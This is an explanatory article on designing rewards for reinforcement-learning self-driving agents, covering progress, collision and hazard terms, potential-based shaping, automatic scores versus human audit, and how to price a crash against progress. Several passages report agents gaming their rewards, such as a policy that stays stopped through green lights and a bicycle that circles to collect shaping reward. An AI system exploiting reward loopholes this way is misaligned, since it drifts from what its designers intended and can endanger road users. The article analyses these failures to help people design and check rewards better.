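# Designing rewards for safe self-driving agents and checking the results by human audit

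## What a driving agent is rewarded for and how it is judged

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, a formula turns the outcome into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the software so that actions that lead to high numbers become more likely. For self-driving cars, the trials happen almost entirely in simulation, where crashes injure no one.

The usual alternative is imitation learning, where a model learns to copy recorded human drives. In *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that small errors build on each other once the model is steering, so a slight drift from the centre of the lane can end with the car off the road, and that recordings contain few recoveries to learn from. Reinforcement learning gives the car practice at recovering from its own errors during training, but it requires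 someone to define good driving as a number.

### A van in the lane

A self-driving car comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane. To pass, it has to enter the oncoming lane, where a stream of traffic limits the view ahead. A pedestrian may be about to step out from behind the van. The car can wait, edge out slowly until it can see farther ahead, or pull out and pass quickly.

The *state* is everything about this situation that affects what happens next: positions, speeds, traffic lights, and the pedestrian if there is one. The car receives only an observation of the state. An *action* is what the car does at one time step, and the *policy* is the trained rule that turns observations into actions. In *DriveZero* (2026), a system from the carmaker Xiaomi, the policy trained by reinforcement learning is a neural network with 5.7 million adjustable values. It receives the recent positions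 of up to 96 road users, pieces of the local map and the traffic lights. Five times a second, it outputs two numbers that set how quickly to change the acceleration and the steering angle.

After each step the car gets a *reward*, a single number. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole drive:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is a plain sum. *DriveZero* uses 0.99 at five steps a second, so a reward ten seconds away counts for about 61 percent of its full value. At ten steps a second, the same discount factor would leave only 37 percent. Waiting ten seconds behind the van shrinks the value of every reward on the far side, so discounting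 gives the agent a reason to pull out now. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, therefore count it as a warning sign when a paper about rewards omits the discount factor or step length.

Training aims to maximize expected return, the average return over many drives. In most versions of the scene, nobody is standing behind the van. The pedestrian's weight in the average is therefore only how often the simulator puts one there, multiplied by the penalty the designer sets for hitting them.

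Two training algorithms appear often in this field. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and limits how far a single update can move the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several attempts at the same situation and reinforces those that scored above the group's average.

### Progress, safety and hazard

Designers nearly always build the reward from several terms. A *progress term* rewards the agent for moving along the route or arriving. A *safety term* penalizes bad outcomes, such as a collision or leaving the road. A *hazard term* penalizes danger before any contact, for example when the time to collision (the seconds until contact if both road users keep moving as they are) becomes short. Many rewards also include comfort terms that penalize jerky steering or hard braking.

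Hazard terms are by far the rarest of these. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It lists about seventy with a collision penalty, two with a penalty on time to collision, and one with a penalty for a near miss with a pedestrian. A few others reward distance from obstacles or from the car in front.

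Some invented figures show how the terms pull apart. Suppose that in twenty seconds waiting gains nothing, edging out gains 60 metres and passing fast gains 200, at one point per metre. Edging out ends in a collision once in 10,000 attempts and passing fast once in 500, and a collision costs 100,000 points. Edging out spends three seconds with a time to collision under two seconds, passing fast spends one, and each such second costs 20 points. Without discounting, the average returns are these:

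| Manoeuvre | Progress term alone | Progress and safety | Progress, safety and hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge out | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Pass fast | 200 | 0 | −20 |

Each added term changes which action scores highest. With progress alone, the best choice is to pass fast. Adding the collision penalty makes edging out the best choice, and adding the hazard penalty makes it best to wait behind the van for as long as the van stays there. If the hazard penalty falls to 10 points a second, edging out is best again. A safety term with no progress term would also favour waiting, since a stationary car rarely hits anybody.

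In the hazard column, edging out incurs a penalty of 60 points and passing fast incurs 20, although most people would call the fast pass more dangerous. Edging out scores worse because the front of the slow car is in the way of oncoming traffic for longer. The pedestrian adds nothing to either penalty, because someone standing still behind a van is not on course to hit anything.

### Reward, automatic score and human judgement

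The training algorithm uses the reward to learn a driving policy. Researchers then test the finished policy with an automatic score, which a program computes using fixed rules or a model, without anyone reviewing the drive. Both the reward and the score are proxies for whether people who reviewed the drive would call it good and safe. It is very important to distinguish the reward, the score and the reviewers' judgment, which papers often conflate.

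The reward can differ from the other two partly because designers change it to make learning easier. For example, they may reward staying near the lane centre, because a policy learns slowly when its reward depends only on arrivals and crashes. Adding reward to guide learning, rather than to measure what the designer wants, is called *reward shaping*. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed. They recommend defining the shaping reward separately from the true reward and reporting both returns.

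*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in the reward used to train Roach, an earlier reinforcement-learning driver. Roach earned reward at each step for matching a target speed. The target is zero at a red light, so a stationary car earns the full reward. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and turn green briefly, and some policies learned to stay stopped through the green and wait for the next red. Many training runs got past this stage, but the final policy still slowed down when it approached green lights.

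Jaeger and colleagues replaced the reward with one based only on the share of the route completed. The reward is reduced while the car breaks softer rules such as the speed limit, and a collision ends the drive. Because the total reward is capped at 100 percent of the route, the car gains nothing by waiting. Their test metric is CARLA's Driving Score, which multiplies route completion by a penalty for each infraction. The reward differs from the score (it also penalises speeding), but a drive that earns the maximum reward also earns the maximum score.

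*FocusDrive* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) used the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) both as the reward for training a camera-based model with GRPO and as the test of that model. PDMS combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. A higher test score in this set-up shows that the optimisation worked. Whether the driving improved depends on how well PDMS describes driving, which PDMS results cannot show.

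Results on the NAVSIM benchmark, which scores planned paths on recorded scenes, give some reason to worry about this. *DriveZero*'s best camera-only planner reached a PDMS of 95.3, against 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings. The humans scored 100 on collisions, staying in the drivable area and time to collision, while the planner scored 99.2, 99.4 and 97.3. The planner scored higher only on progress, with 92.5 against 87.5. *DriveZero* illustrates this with scenes in which the human hesitates or stays stopped although the road ahead is clear. Those drivers may simply have been slow, but a person who held back behind the van because somebody might step out could lose points in the same way.

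Automatic scores also rely on definitions of good driving that sometimes conflict. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) noted this in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, where they tested one policy, Gigaflow, on three benchmarks. CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. The nuPlan benchmark, built from recorded drives, does not penalize running red lights and strongly rewards forward progress.

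The same researchers then analysed the 187 collisions that Waymax, a simulator that replays Waymo's recordings, had registered in 44,097 scenarios. They concluded that other simulated vehicles had caused more than half, for instance by swerving into the car, and that in most of the rest the scenario had begun with the car already in collision, typically with a pedestrian. They judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault, so by their assessment the raw count overstated the policy's own crashes almost fortyfold. The researchers had built the policy themselves, but they published videos of every infraction, so outsiders can check their judgements.

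A *human audit* is a planned review in which people go through recorded or simulated drives to check an automatic score. One difficulty is that reviewers may disagree about whether the car edging round the van is considerate or pushy. Knox and colleagues point out that passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, regulators and manufacturers have different interests in the same drive, and that driving culture varies by region.

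Developers with very large fleets can't have people watch all the driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate AI "Critic" that searches millions of road miles a week, and tens of billions in simulation, for bad driving, and leaves the hardest cases to engineers. Waymo writes that without it, the driving system risks "grading its own homework". Separating the Critic from the driving system is sensible, but the Critic's output is still an automatic score that someone has to check.

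### Closed loop and open loop

In *closed-loop* testing, the car's actions change what happens next. For example, the car edges out, an oncoming driver slows, the car gets a clearer view, and the policy decides again. In *open-loop* testing, the policy plans a path and a program scores the plan against a recording. The oncoming driver keeps coming at the recorded speed whatever the car does. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay.

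Much of the testing in current papers falls between open-loop and closed-loop. In the first version of NAVSIM, the policy plans once and follows that plan for four seconds, while the rest of the scene does not react to the car. *DriveZero* labels this "pseudo closed-loop"; Yang and colleagues think it is best viewed as open-loop testing with simulated metrics. The second version of NAVSIM adds another stage, with synthetic views that depend on what the car did in the first stage. The label matters for a manoeuvre like edging out, in which the car moves forward to see more and then chooses what to do. A test that fixes a four-second path at the start does not allow that choice.

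Even when the policy receives new observations as it drives, the behaviour of the other traffic can change its score substantially. In nuPlan, the other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or follow a simple rule for keeping their distance from whatever is in front. *DriveZero* reports that, on a standard set of 1,118 scenarios, a car that repeats the original human drive scores 93.5 among recorded traffic and 80.3 among responsive traffic, even though its driving is identical in both. Presumably the responsive vehicles drift away from the recording and the replayed car can't adjust to them.

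### Where this training is in use

The purest cases are research agents that run only in simulation and receive exact positions instead of camera images. Jaeger and colleagues trained theirs on 300 million simulated steps in CARLA over a week on one eight-GPU machine. Gigaflow drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days on similar hardware. It learned by *self-play*, in which the same policy controls every road user in the simulation.

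Self-play supplies endless interaction without human data, but it also teaches some bad habits. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that policies trained this way can settle on conventions that work among themselves but don't fit human drivers. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies meant for eventual use in Tartu, Estonia, that ignored stop signs, relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, and exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines. A policy that relies too heavily on cooperation might pull out round the van because every oncoming car in training had given way.

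Some developers use the simulated driver as a teacher. In *DriveZero*, Xiaomi's team trained a policy with PPO for about 21 hours on 96 GPUs, then trained a camera-only planner to reproduce the policy's paths. A version of the teacher that uses the car's own perception software has also driven a small fleet in real traffic, but the paper's only evidence from the road is a demonstration on one crowded urban route.

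The most active area is now *post-training*. Developers first teach a model by imitation to turn camera images into a planned path, then refine it with rewards or other feedback. *FocusDrive* is an example, and according to Yang and colleagues, most reinforcement learning at this stage uses GRPO or a variant of it. NVIDIA has taken the same approach with its Alpamayo models, which write out their reasoning before they plan. The reward in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) penalises explanations that don't match the action. *ReasonBreak* (2026) looked for weaknesses in Alpamayo 1, which had supervised training only, and Alpamayo 1.5, which added reinforcement learning.

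Waymo, whose cars carry paying passengers, says reinforcement learning is one of the techniques that its closed-loop simulation makes possible. It also describes reinforcement learning as part of a separate onboard system that checks each planned path before the car follows it. Results from real vehicles are scarce outside companies of that size. Yang and colleagues found a handful but could not readily compare them because the vehicles, sensors, scenarios and metrics all differed.

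## Writing the progress, safety and hazard terms

A reward term needs a formula that the simulator can evaluate at every step of a drive. *Sparse* terms are zero at nearly every step and large at a few, such as the moment of a crash. *Dense* terms return a useful number at every step, or at every step in a common situation. A policy learns faster from dense terms, but they also give it many more chances to collect reward for behavior the designer did not intend. Every formula below rewards bad driving in some fairly ordinary scene, and a designer should look for that scene before training.

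### Progress and arrival

The usual progress term is the distance gained along the route. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, divide it by the farthest the car could travel in one step:

$$r_{\text{progress}} = \frac{d_{\text{travelled}}}{v_{\max}\,\Delta t}$$

Here $v_{\max}$ is the car's top speed and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, so the term is 1 at full speed and 0 at a standstill. The term is dense and measures how quickly the car advances, so it gives twice as much reward per second for passing a school gate at 40 km/h as at 20 km/h.

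Progress has to be measured along the road and take direction into account. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found many papers that reward speed or distance travelled, which lets a car earn reward while driving away from its destination. Straight-line distance to the goal is misleading wherever the road first leads away from the goal. Even correctly measured route progress has a flaw, which Knox and colleagues illustrate with two taxi services, one that always drops passengers halfway and another that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Both make the same average progress, though hardly anyone would choose the first.

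An arrival bonus is sparse and measures whether the car completed the trip. Abouelazm's team give the full bonus if the car finishes near the lane centre and half otherwise. The bonus is the same whether the car waited for a gap or forced a cyclist to brake, and discounting makes it worth more the sooner the car arrives.

### Collisions, leaving the road and red lights

The simplest safety term subtracts a fixed amount for any collision. This penalty is sparse, and it doesn't depend on how bad the collision is, so a car with this reward gains nothing by braking once a crash is unavoidable.

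Scaling the penalty by impact speed fixes that. LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, used $-1000\,(v^2 + 0.5)$, with $v$ in metres per second. *Balancing Progress and Safety* uses a gentler slope:

$$r_{\text{collision}} = -50\left(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{v}{v_{\max}}\right)$$

If the car's top speed is 6 m/s, the penalty is 50 points for a crash at full speed and about 29 for a crash at 1 m/s. Under the LeTS-Drive formula, the full-speed penalty is 24 times the penalty at 1 m/s. Both formulas use only the car's own speed, so a car that pulls out in front of a lorry and stops before the impact gets the smallest possible penalty. Both also give the same penalty for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting a bollard at the same speed, although some other rewards set penalties that depend on what the car hits.

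Penalties for leaving the road are usually sparse too. In the same 2025 reward, leaving the road subtracts 50 points at any speed and ends the drive. Suppose the car can avoid a stopped vehicle only by steering onto an empty verge. Hitting the vehicle at 3 m/s subtracts 37.5 points, so the collision scores higher than steering onto the verge.

*Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) applies a large penalty when the car is moving near the stop line at a red light. The term is zero for most of the drive, and it uses motion near the line as a stand-in for crossing it. A car that rolls slowly up to the line may spend more steps moving in the penalty zone than one that speeds through.

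### Distance, time to collision and comfort

Guillen-Perez's reward also has a distance margin, a penalty that grows quadratically once another road user comes closer than a safe distance. A standard way to write such a term is

$$r_{\text{distance}} = -\left(\frac{\max(0,\; d_{\text{safe}} - d)}{d_{\text{safe}}}\right)^{2}$$

where $d$ is the distance and $d_{\text{safe}}$ the margin. It is dense in traffic and measures nearness, whatever the motion. In a queue at the lights, the car can reduce its penalty by stopping well short of the vehicle ahead, even if that leaves it blocking a junction.

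For two vehicles in line, time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. A TTC penalty applies below some threshold $t$:

$$r_{\text{TTC}} = \begin{cases} -f(\text{TTC}) & \text{if } \text{TTC} < t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function $f$ may be a constant, or the inverse of TTC, so that the penalty rises as contact approaches. The agent receives the penalty before any crash and at every dangerous step. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues favours TTC over distance or headway (the gap to the vehicle ahead), because a short TTC requires an immediate response and a short gap may not. That is a good reason to include TTC, but not to drop headway. If a car follows five metres behind a lorry and both are travelling at 100 km/h, the TTC is infinite and the car receives no penalty until the lorry brakes.

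Comfort terms are dense and measure how rough the ride is. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, the comfort term averages acceleration, steering rate and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), each as a share of its maximum, and negates the result. An emergency stop scores badly on this term, so if comfort had a heavy weight, the car might brake too gently to avoid a crash. The danger is small here because the weight is only 1/16, and braking at the limit loses about 0.02 points a step before jerk is counted. As printed, the formula has no absolute-value signs and so rewards braking; anyone copying it would need to add them.

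### A hazard term built from stopping distances

The main proposal in *Balancing Progress and Safety* is a more elaborate hazard term. The paper responds to a failure that Knox and colleagues described, in which an obstacle blocks the road and the penalties for making no progress add up until crashing scores better than waiting. The new term adapts Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a framework that calculates how much room a car needs to avoid a collision under worst-case assumptions about what everyone does next.

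The calculation starts with the gap between the car and another vehicle or obstacle, lengthwise ($g_x$) and sideways ($g_y$), after subtracting the space the two bodies take up. The simulator then sets a desired clearance in each direction, $r_x$ and $r_y$. One version of the penalty uses fixed clearances of 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways. Another computes them from the motion. For a stationary obstacle ahead, the lengthwise clearance is

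$$r_x = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b}$$

This is the distance the car covers if it accelerates at $a$ = 6 m/s² for a reaction time $\rho$ of 0.3 seconds and then brakes at only $b$ = 4 m/s². The distance is about 4 metres at a starting speed of 3 m/s and 9.7 metres at 6 m/s. For a vehicle ahead travelling in the same direction, the formula subtracts the distance that vehicle needs to stop when braking as hard as it can. For an oncoming vehicle, it adds the distance that vehicle would cover under the same pessimistic assumptions.

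The gaps and clearances then go into a single penalty:

$$p = \left[\left(\frac{g_x}{r_x}\right)^{P_x} + \left(\frac{g_y}{r_y}\right)^{P_y} + 1\right]^{-4}$$

The exponents $P_x$ and $P_y$ are 2 or 4, depending on whether the vehicles are following, meeting or crossing. The penalty is 1 when the bodies touch. For an obstacle directly ahead, it has fallen to 1/16 when the gap equals the desired clearance. (That requires treating a negative gap as zero, which the printed formula omits. Without it, an obstacle straight ahead would incur almost no fixed-clearance penalty.)

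For vehicles on crossing paths, a penalty based on TTC replaces the motion-based penalty. The simulator draws a circle around each vehicle, assumes that both accelerate towards each other, and computes when the circles would meet. The penalty is $-\log_{10}(\text{TTC}/7)$, limited to between 0 and 1. It is 0 at 7 seconds or more, 0.3 at 3.5 seconds, and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less.

Finally, the reward subtracts the average of the fixed-clearance and motion-based penalties, using only the most dangerous neighbour. The penalty for being squeezed between two lorries is therefore no larger than for being close to one. The largest hazard penalty is 1 point a step, which cancels the reward for driving at full speed.

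Abouelazm and colleagues tested the term in CARLA by training agents with a front camera and a laser scanner at seven intersections without traffic lights, then testing them at three others. They compared three rewards, using the same network, training settings and number of training steps for each. Each cell below gives the percentages of test drives at traffic densities of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, where 1.0 is the most traffic the scenario allows.

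| Reward | Arrived | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and progress | 34.2 / 26.6 / 21.2 | 42.5 / 55.6 / 61.9 | 23.2 / 17.7 / 16.7 |
| Plus lane-keeping, target speed and comfort | 64.0 / 45.5 / 36.3 | 35.5 / 53.9 / 62.7 | 0.2 / 0.1 / 0.0 |
| Plus the hazard term | 73.1 / 60.6 / 48.4 | 19.6 / 30.5 / 38.8 | 7.3 / 8.9 / 12.8 |

The abstract reports a 21 percent drop in collisions, but that figure matches the average difference between the last two rows in percentage points. The relative drop is about 42 percent. Exits from the road rose by almost 10 points on average, so arrivals improved by only 12 points. The researchers call this a necessary trade-off. The hazard term plausibly pushed the car sideways, away from other vehicles, and sometimes off the road. Average speed hardly changed in the denser traffic, so the agent did not lower its collision rate just by driving slowly.

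The blocked-road problem also partly remains. The reward includes a penalty for deviating from a target speed of 4 m/s, so a stationary car loses 0.125 points a step. Without discounting, a car that waits for a little over 200 steps loses more points than it would in a collision at crawling speed. The researchers reduce the danger by ending each drive at a time limit, with no penalty for reaching it, so whether crashing ever scores better than waiting depends on the time limit and the discount factor.

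### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The lane-keeping part of that reward is reward shaping, because staying near the centre of the lane is not itself a goal of the trip. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 papers published from 2017 to 2020. Rewards in these papers discouraged changing lanes, steering anything but straight, and having the turn signal on. Of the eight papers that Knox's team examined closely, none separated the shaping from the true reward, and only two acknowledged using shaping.

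Later surveys suggest the practice has continued. In the CARLA papers that Delavari and colleagues reviewed, nearly forty rewards penalise deviation from the lane centre or planned path. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says shaping is still effective in practice, but warns that it can leave a car crawling behind other vehicles indefinitely and lower the best performance the agent could reach.

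The classic failure of a progress term is that the agent learns to go in circles. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theory of shaping, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain a point every two steps indefinitely by moving back and forth without reaching the goal. In a similar case from a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

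The remedy in the lecture is to charge 3 points for each step back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general version. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which estimates how promising the state is. The shaping reward at each step is the change in potential, with the new state's potential discounted:

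$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over a whole drive, the shaping adds this amount to the return:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T+1}\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign, when the car enters the state, and once with a minus sign, when the car leaves it, so these terms cancel. If the potential of every final state is zero, whether the drive ended in arrival or a crash, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that zero potential at the end is the only requirement when drives have a finite length, and that the potential need not be a good estimate of anything.

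The same result holds for individual actions. If $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, shaping changes it to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The subtracted term is the same for every action in that state, so their order doesn't change. Ng's team also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other form of shaping guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same.

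The guarantee covers which policy is best but not how fast the agent finds it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the speed depends on the agent's initial estimates and on the other rewards, and that merely shifting the potential can make the shaping more effective.

An ordinary hazard penalty, by contrast, adds $-\sum_t \gamma^t h(s_t)$ to the return, where $h(s)$ measures the danger in state $s$. These terms don't cancel, so a drive with more dangerous steps has a lower return. In the van example, the penalty was enough to make waiting score higher than edging out.

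The designer could instead use the same danger measure as a potential, with $\Phi(s) = -h(s)$. Ignoring discounting, the car loses points as it enters danger and gets them back as it leaves. If it crashes, it gets them back on impact, because the final potential has to be zero. Since all three manoeuvres start in a safe state, the extra total is zero for each, and edging out is best again. The signal can still help the agent learn which situations lead to crashes. *ScenePilot* (2026), a generator of dangerous test scenarios, uses potential-based shaping in this way to train a predictor of collision risk, because most frames contain no collision to learn from.

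### Whether danger counts in itself

A designer has to decide whether the hazard term is there to help the agent learn, or because close calls are bad even when nobody gets hurt.

The argument for treating the hazard term as guidance is that the collision penalty already lowers a manoeuvre's expected return in proportion to its chance of a crash. If the simulator is realistic and the collision penalty is the right size (which the next section discusses), that reduction fully accounts for the risk, and a further penalty makes the car too timid. Hazard measures are also crude. In the van example, the TTC penalty was larger for edging out than for the riskier fast pass. Knox and colleagues classify rewards for keeping away from other vehicles as shaping.

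However, people object to having risk imposed on them. A pedestrian who has to jump back from a car has been wronged in some way even if it misses, and the police can stop a driver for tailgating without waiting for a crash. Knox's team describe the fear a passenger feels when the driver brakes later than expected, even though the situation turns out to be safe. They use the example to argue for including passenger experience, but it also supports counting some hazards as harms.

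A more practical argument is that simulators get some things wrong, and a car that relies on their exact details has no margin for error. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target past two pillars. The policy could not observe the pillars' size or exact position. A collision penalty is the same everywhere outside a pillar, so when every step is penalized, the highest-reward path runs right along the pillar's surface. Policies trained without a distance penalty kept a minimum clearance of 9.6 mm. When Hao widened the pillars from a radius of 30 mm to 55 mm, fewer than 10 percent of these policies' attempts reached the target safely.

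With a distance penalty like the one above, the clearance was 47.9 mm and the safe success rate stayed above 88 percent, at the cost of a path about 19 percent longer. Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a margin in only one or two of ten training runs. (Despite the "potential field" in its name, Hao's penalty is a plain cost on each state and is meant to change the best policy.)

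This is good evidence that a penalty before contact can do something a larger collision penalty does not, but weaker evidence that closeness is bad in itself. Hao deliberately trained the policy with a single pillar size to test it on sizes absent from training. If the sizes had varied in training, paths that skimmed the pillars would have crashed more often, and the collision penalty alone might have taught the policy to keep some distance. A designer who can vary the simulator more may therefore need the hazard term less.

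The disagreement is about whether, of two drives with the same true chance of a crash, the one that frightens fewer people is better. If the designer thinks it is, the hazard term belongs in the true reward with a stated weight, and the final test should also count close calls. If the two drives are equally good, the hazard signal should take the potential-based form or fade out before training ends. For cars on public roads, the less frightening drive seems better, because people who share the road care about more than the number of crashes.

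### Double counting, missing terms and loopholes

The answer also determines whether the reward should include both a near-miss penalty and a collision penalty, as it should if near misses are harms in themselves. If a near miss matters only because it could have become a crash, using both counts the same risk twice, and inflates the penalty more for some maneuvers than others. In the van example, edging out carried an expected collision penalty of 10 points and a hazard penalty of 60, so the total was seven times the expected collision penalty. For the fast pass, the figures were 200 and 20, so the total was only a tenth higher than the expected collision penalty.

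Progress terms often overlap as well. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards both distance gained along the lane and current speed. On a straight road these are nearly the same quantity, so the effective weight on speed is larger than the weight of either term alone. Abouelazm's team avoided an overlap by leaving headway out of their comfort term, reasoning that the hazard term already covered it.

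When a reward has no term for an outcome, the agent is trained as if that outcome did not matter. The 2024 review lists nine papers with no comfort term. *Balancing Progress and Safety* omits yielding to pedestrians at crossings from its reward and says that other work has covered it. An agent trained on this reward has no reason to yield to pedestrians except to avoid a collision or a hazard penalty.

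Loopholes often come from terms that reward a good step without penalizing its reversal. The progress term in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models* multiplies the distance gained by an indicator of whether the car is facing the right way. If the indicator is zero when the car faces backwards, driving back incurs no penalty, and a car could earn reward repeatedly for the same stretch of road. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) instead uses a factor of +1 or −1, which penalizes driving the wrong way.

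Bonuses at every step cause a related problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that they can favour longer episodes, because the agent stops receiving them when it reaches the goal. Some CARLA rewards give a small bonus for every step without a collision, so a car can collect every bonus by staying parked.

Knox and colleagues suggest testing for loopholes by editing a recorded drive as little as possible to remove an undesirable behaviour, then comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. They saw no blatant loopholes in the driving papers they reviewed, but they suspect that designers had already found and patched them by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox's group had adjusted the reward until the agent drove acceptably. Such adjustment removes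 the failures a designer notices with a particular algorithm and training time, but others may appear in a longer training run.

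## Setting the price of a crash against progress

Adding reward terms together sets how much of one offsets another. If a car earns 1 point per 100 metres and loses 100 points in a crash, one crash cancels the reward from 10 km of driving, whether or not the designer thought of it that way. There is no official figure to copy. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that the vehicle safety standards ISO 26262 and SOTIF do not define safety in a way that a reward could use. A designer can still work out the trade-offs that a set of weights implies in a few minutes, before training anything.

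### A parked car and a crash halfway

The simplest check, which Knox and colleagues proposed, compares two outcomes. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would choose the second, so the reward function should give it the higher return.

For example, a reward might give 1 point per 100 metres and 10 points on arrival, with a crash penalty of 100. On a 5 km trip, a car that arrives scores 60 and a parked car scores 0. A car that crashes halfway gets 25 points for distance and loses 100, for a return of −75. This reward passes because crashing scores less than staying parked. With a crash penalty of 20 it would fail, because the same crash would return 5.

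Knox's team had enough information to run this check on nine rewards published between 2017 and 2020. Seven gave the crash a higher return than the parked car, often by a wide margin. The reward in the paper that introduced CARLA gives 1 point per metre and subtracts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage, so the crash returns 501 on a 1 km route. CIRL, a system from 2018, gives the car its speed in km/h as points at every step and subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, so at 60 km/h and ten steps a second, a fifth of a second of driving is enough to offset the penalty.

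A reward can also fail because it punishes parking too harshly. One 2020 system penalised any gap between the car's speed and a target speed. A car that stayed parked until the six-minute time limit scored about −3,711, while the halfway crash scored 175. (Another of the seven rewards came from a racing video game, to which real-world safety standards hardly apply.)

### The crash rate at which driving ties with parking

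Passing the first check only means that a certain crash is worse than parking. Since real driving carries some smaller risk, the second test finds the crash rate at which driving and parking have the same average return. If the car completes $n$ trips for every trip that ends in a halfway crash, the two tie when

$$n = \frac{G_{\text{park}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{park}}}, \qquad \text{km per collision} = (n + 0.5)\,L$$

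Each $G$ is the return from one kind of drive, and $L$ is the trip length. The extra 0.5 is the half-trip that ended in the crash. In the example, $n$ is 75/60, or 1.25, so the *indifference point* is 1.75 × 5 = 8.75 km per collision. A car that crashes every 9 km therefore earns a higher return under this reward than one that stays parked.

Only two of the nine rewards passed the first check, so only those two have an indifference point in this sense. For a reward designed for crossing intersections it was 0.11 km per collision. For LeTS-Drive, the crowd-driving system with the steep speed-scaled penalty, it was 1.02 km. (The crash return printed in that calculation, −515.71, seems to come from a speed in kilometres per second. The correct value is about −2,342, which does give 1.02 km.)

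Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported collisions in the United States. They estimated the rate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying that age group's crash risk by 37. Even under the strictest reward, they found, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as this driver would be acceptable. That works out to roughly 2,000 km per collision for the drunk teenager and 75,000 km for a sober one. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because a simulator counts every contact and police reports include only some, but that can hardly account for a factor of 2,000.

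Solving the formula for the penalty gives the value required for a chosen safety level. For the 5 km trip and a target of $D$ km per collision, the penalty is $60\,(D/5 - 0.5) + 25$. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites two more figures for human drivers that could serve as targets: 800,000 km per police-reported crash across the United States, and 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco.

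| Indifference point (km per collision) | Crash penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 8.75 (the original reward) | 100 |
| 2,000 (drunk teenager) | 24,000 |
| 24,800 (San Francisco) | 298,000 |
| 75,000 (sober teenager) | 900,000 |
| 500,000 | 6 million |
| 800,000 (US average, police-reported) | 9.6 million |

The right collision penalty is not obvious. The law lets a sober teenager drive but not a drunk one, so Knox's team use the two drivers' crash rates as very rough bounds on the risk that American society accepts. By that reasoning, the penalty should be between 24,000 and 900,000. At 6 million, staying parked scores the same as driving with one collision per 500,000 km, although most people would think driving that safely is well worth the risk.

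Knox and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to price everything in money to avoid arbitrary weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a completed trip is worth $10 to everyone it affects, a penalty of 6 million points per collision equals $1 million. That is far too much for a scraped bumper and less than a tenth of the official value of a life. This is another reason to scale the penalty with severity.

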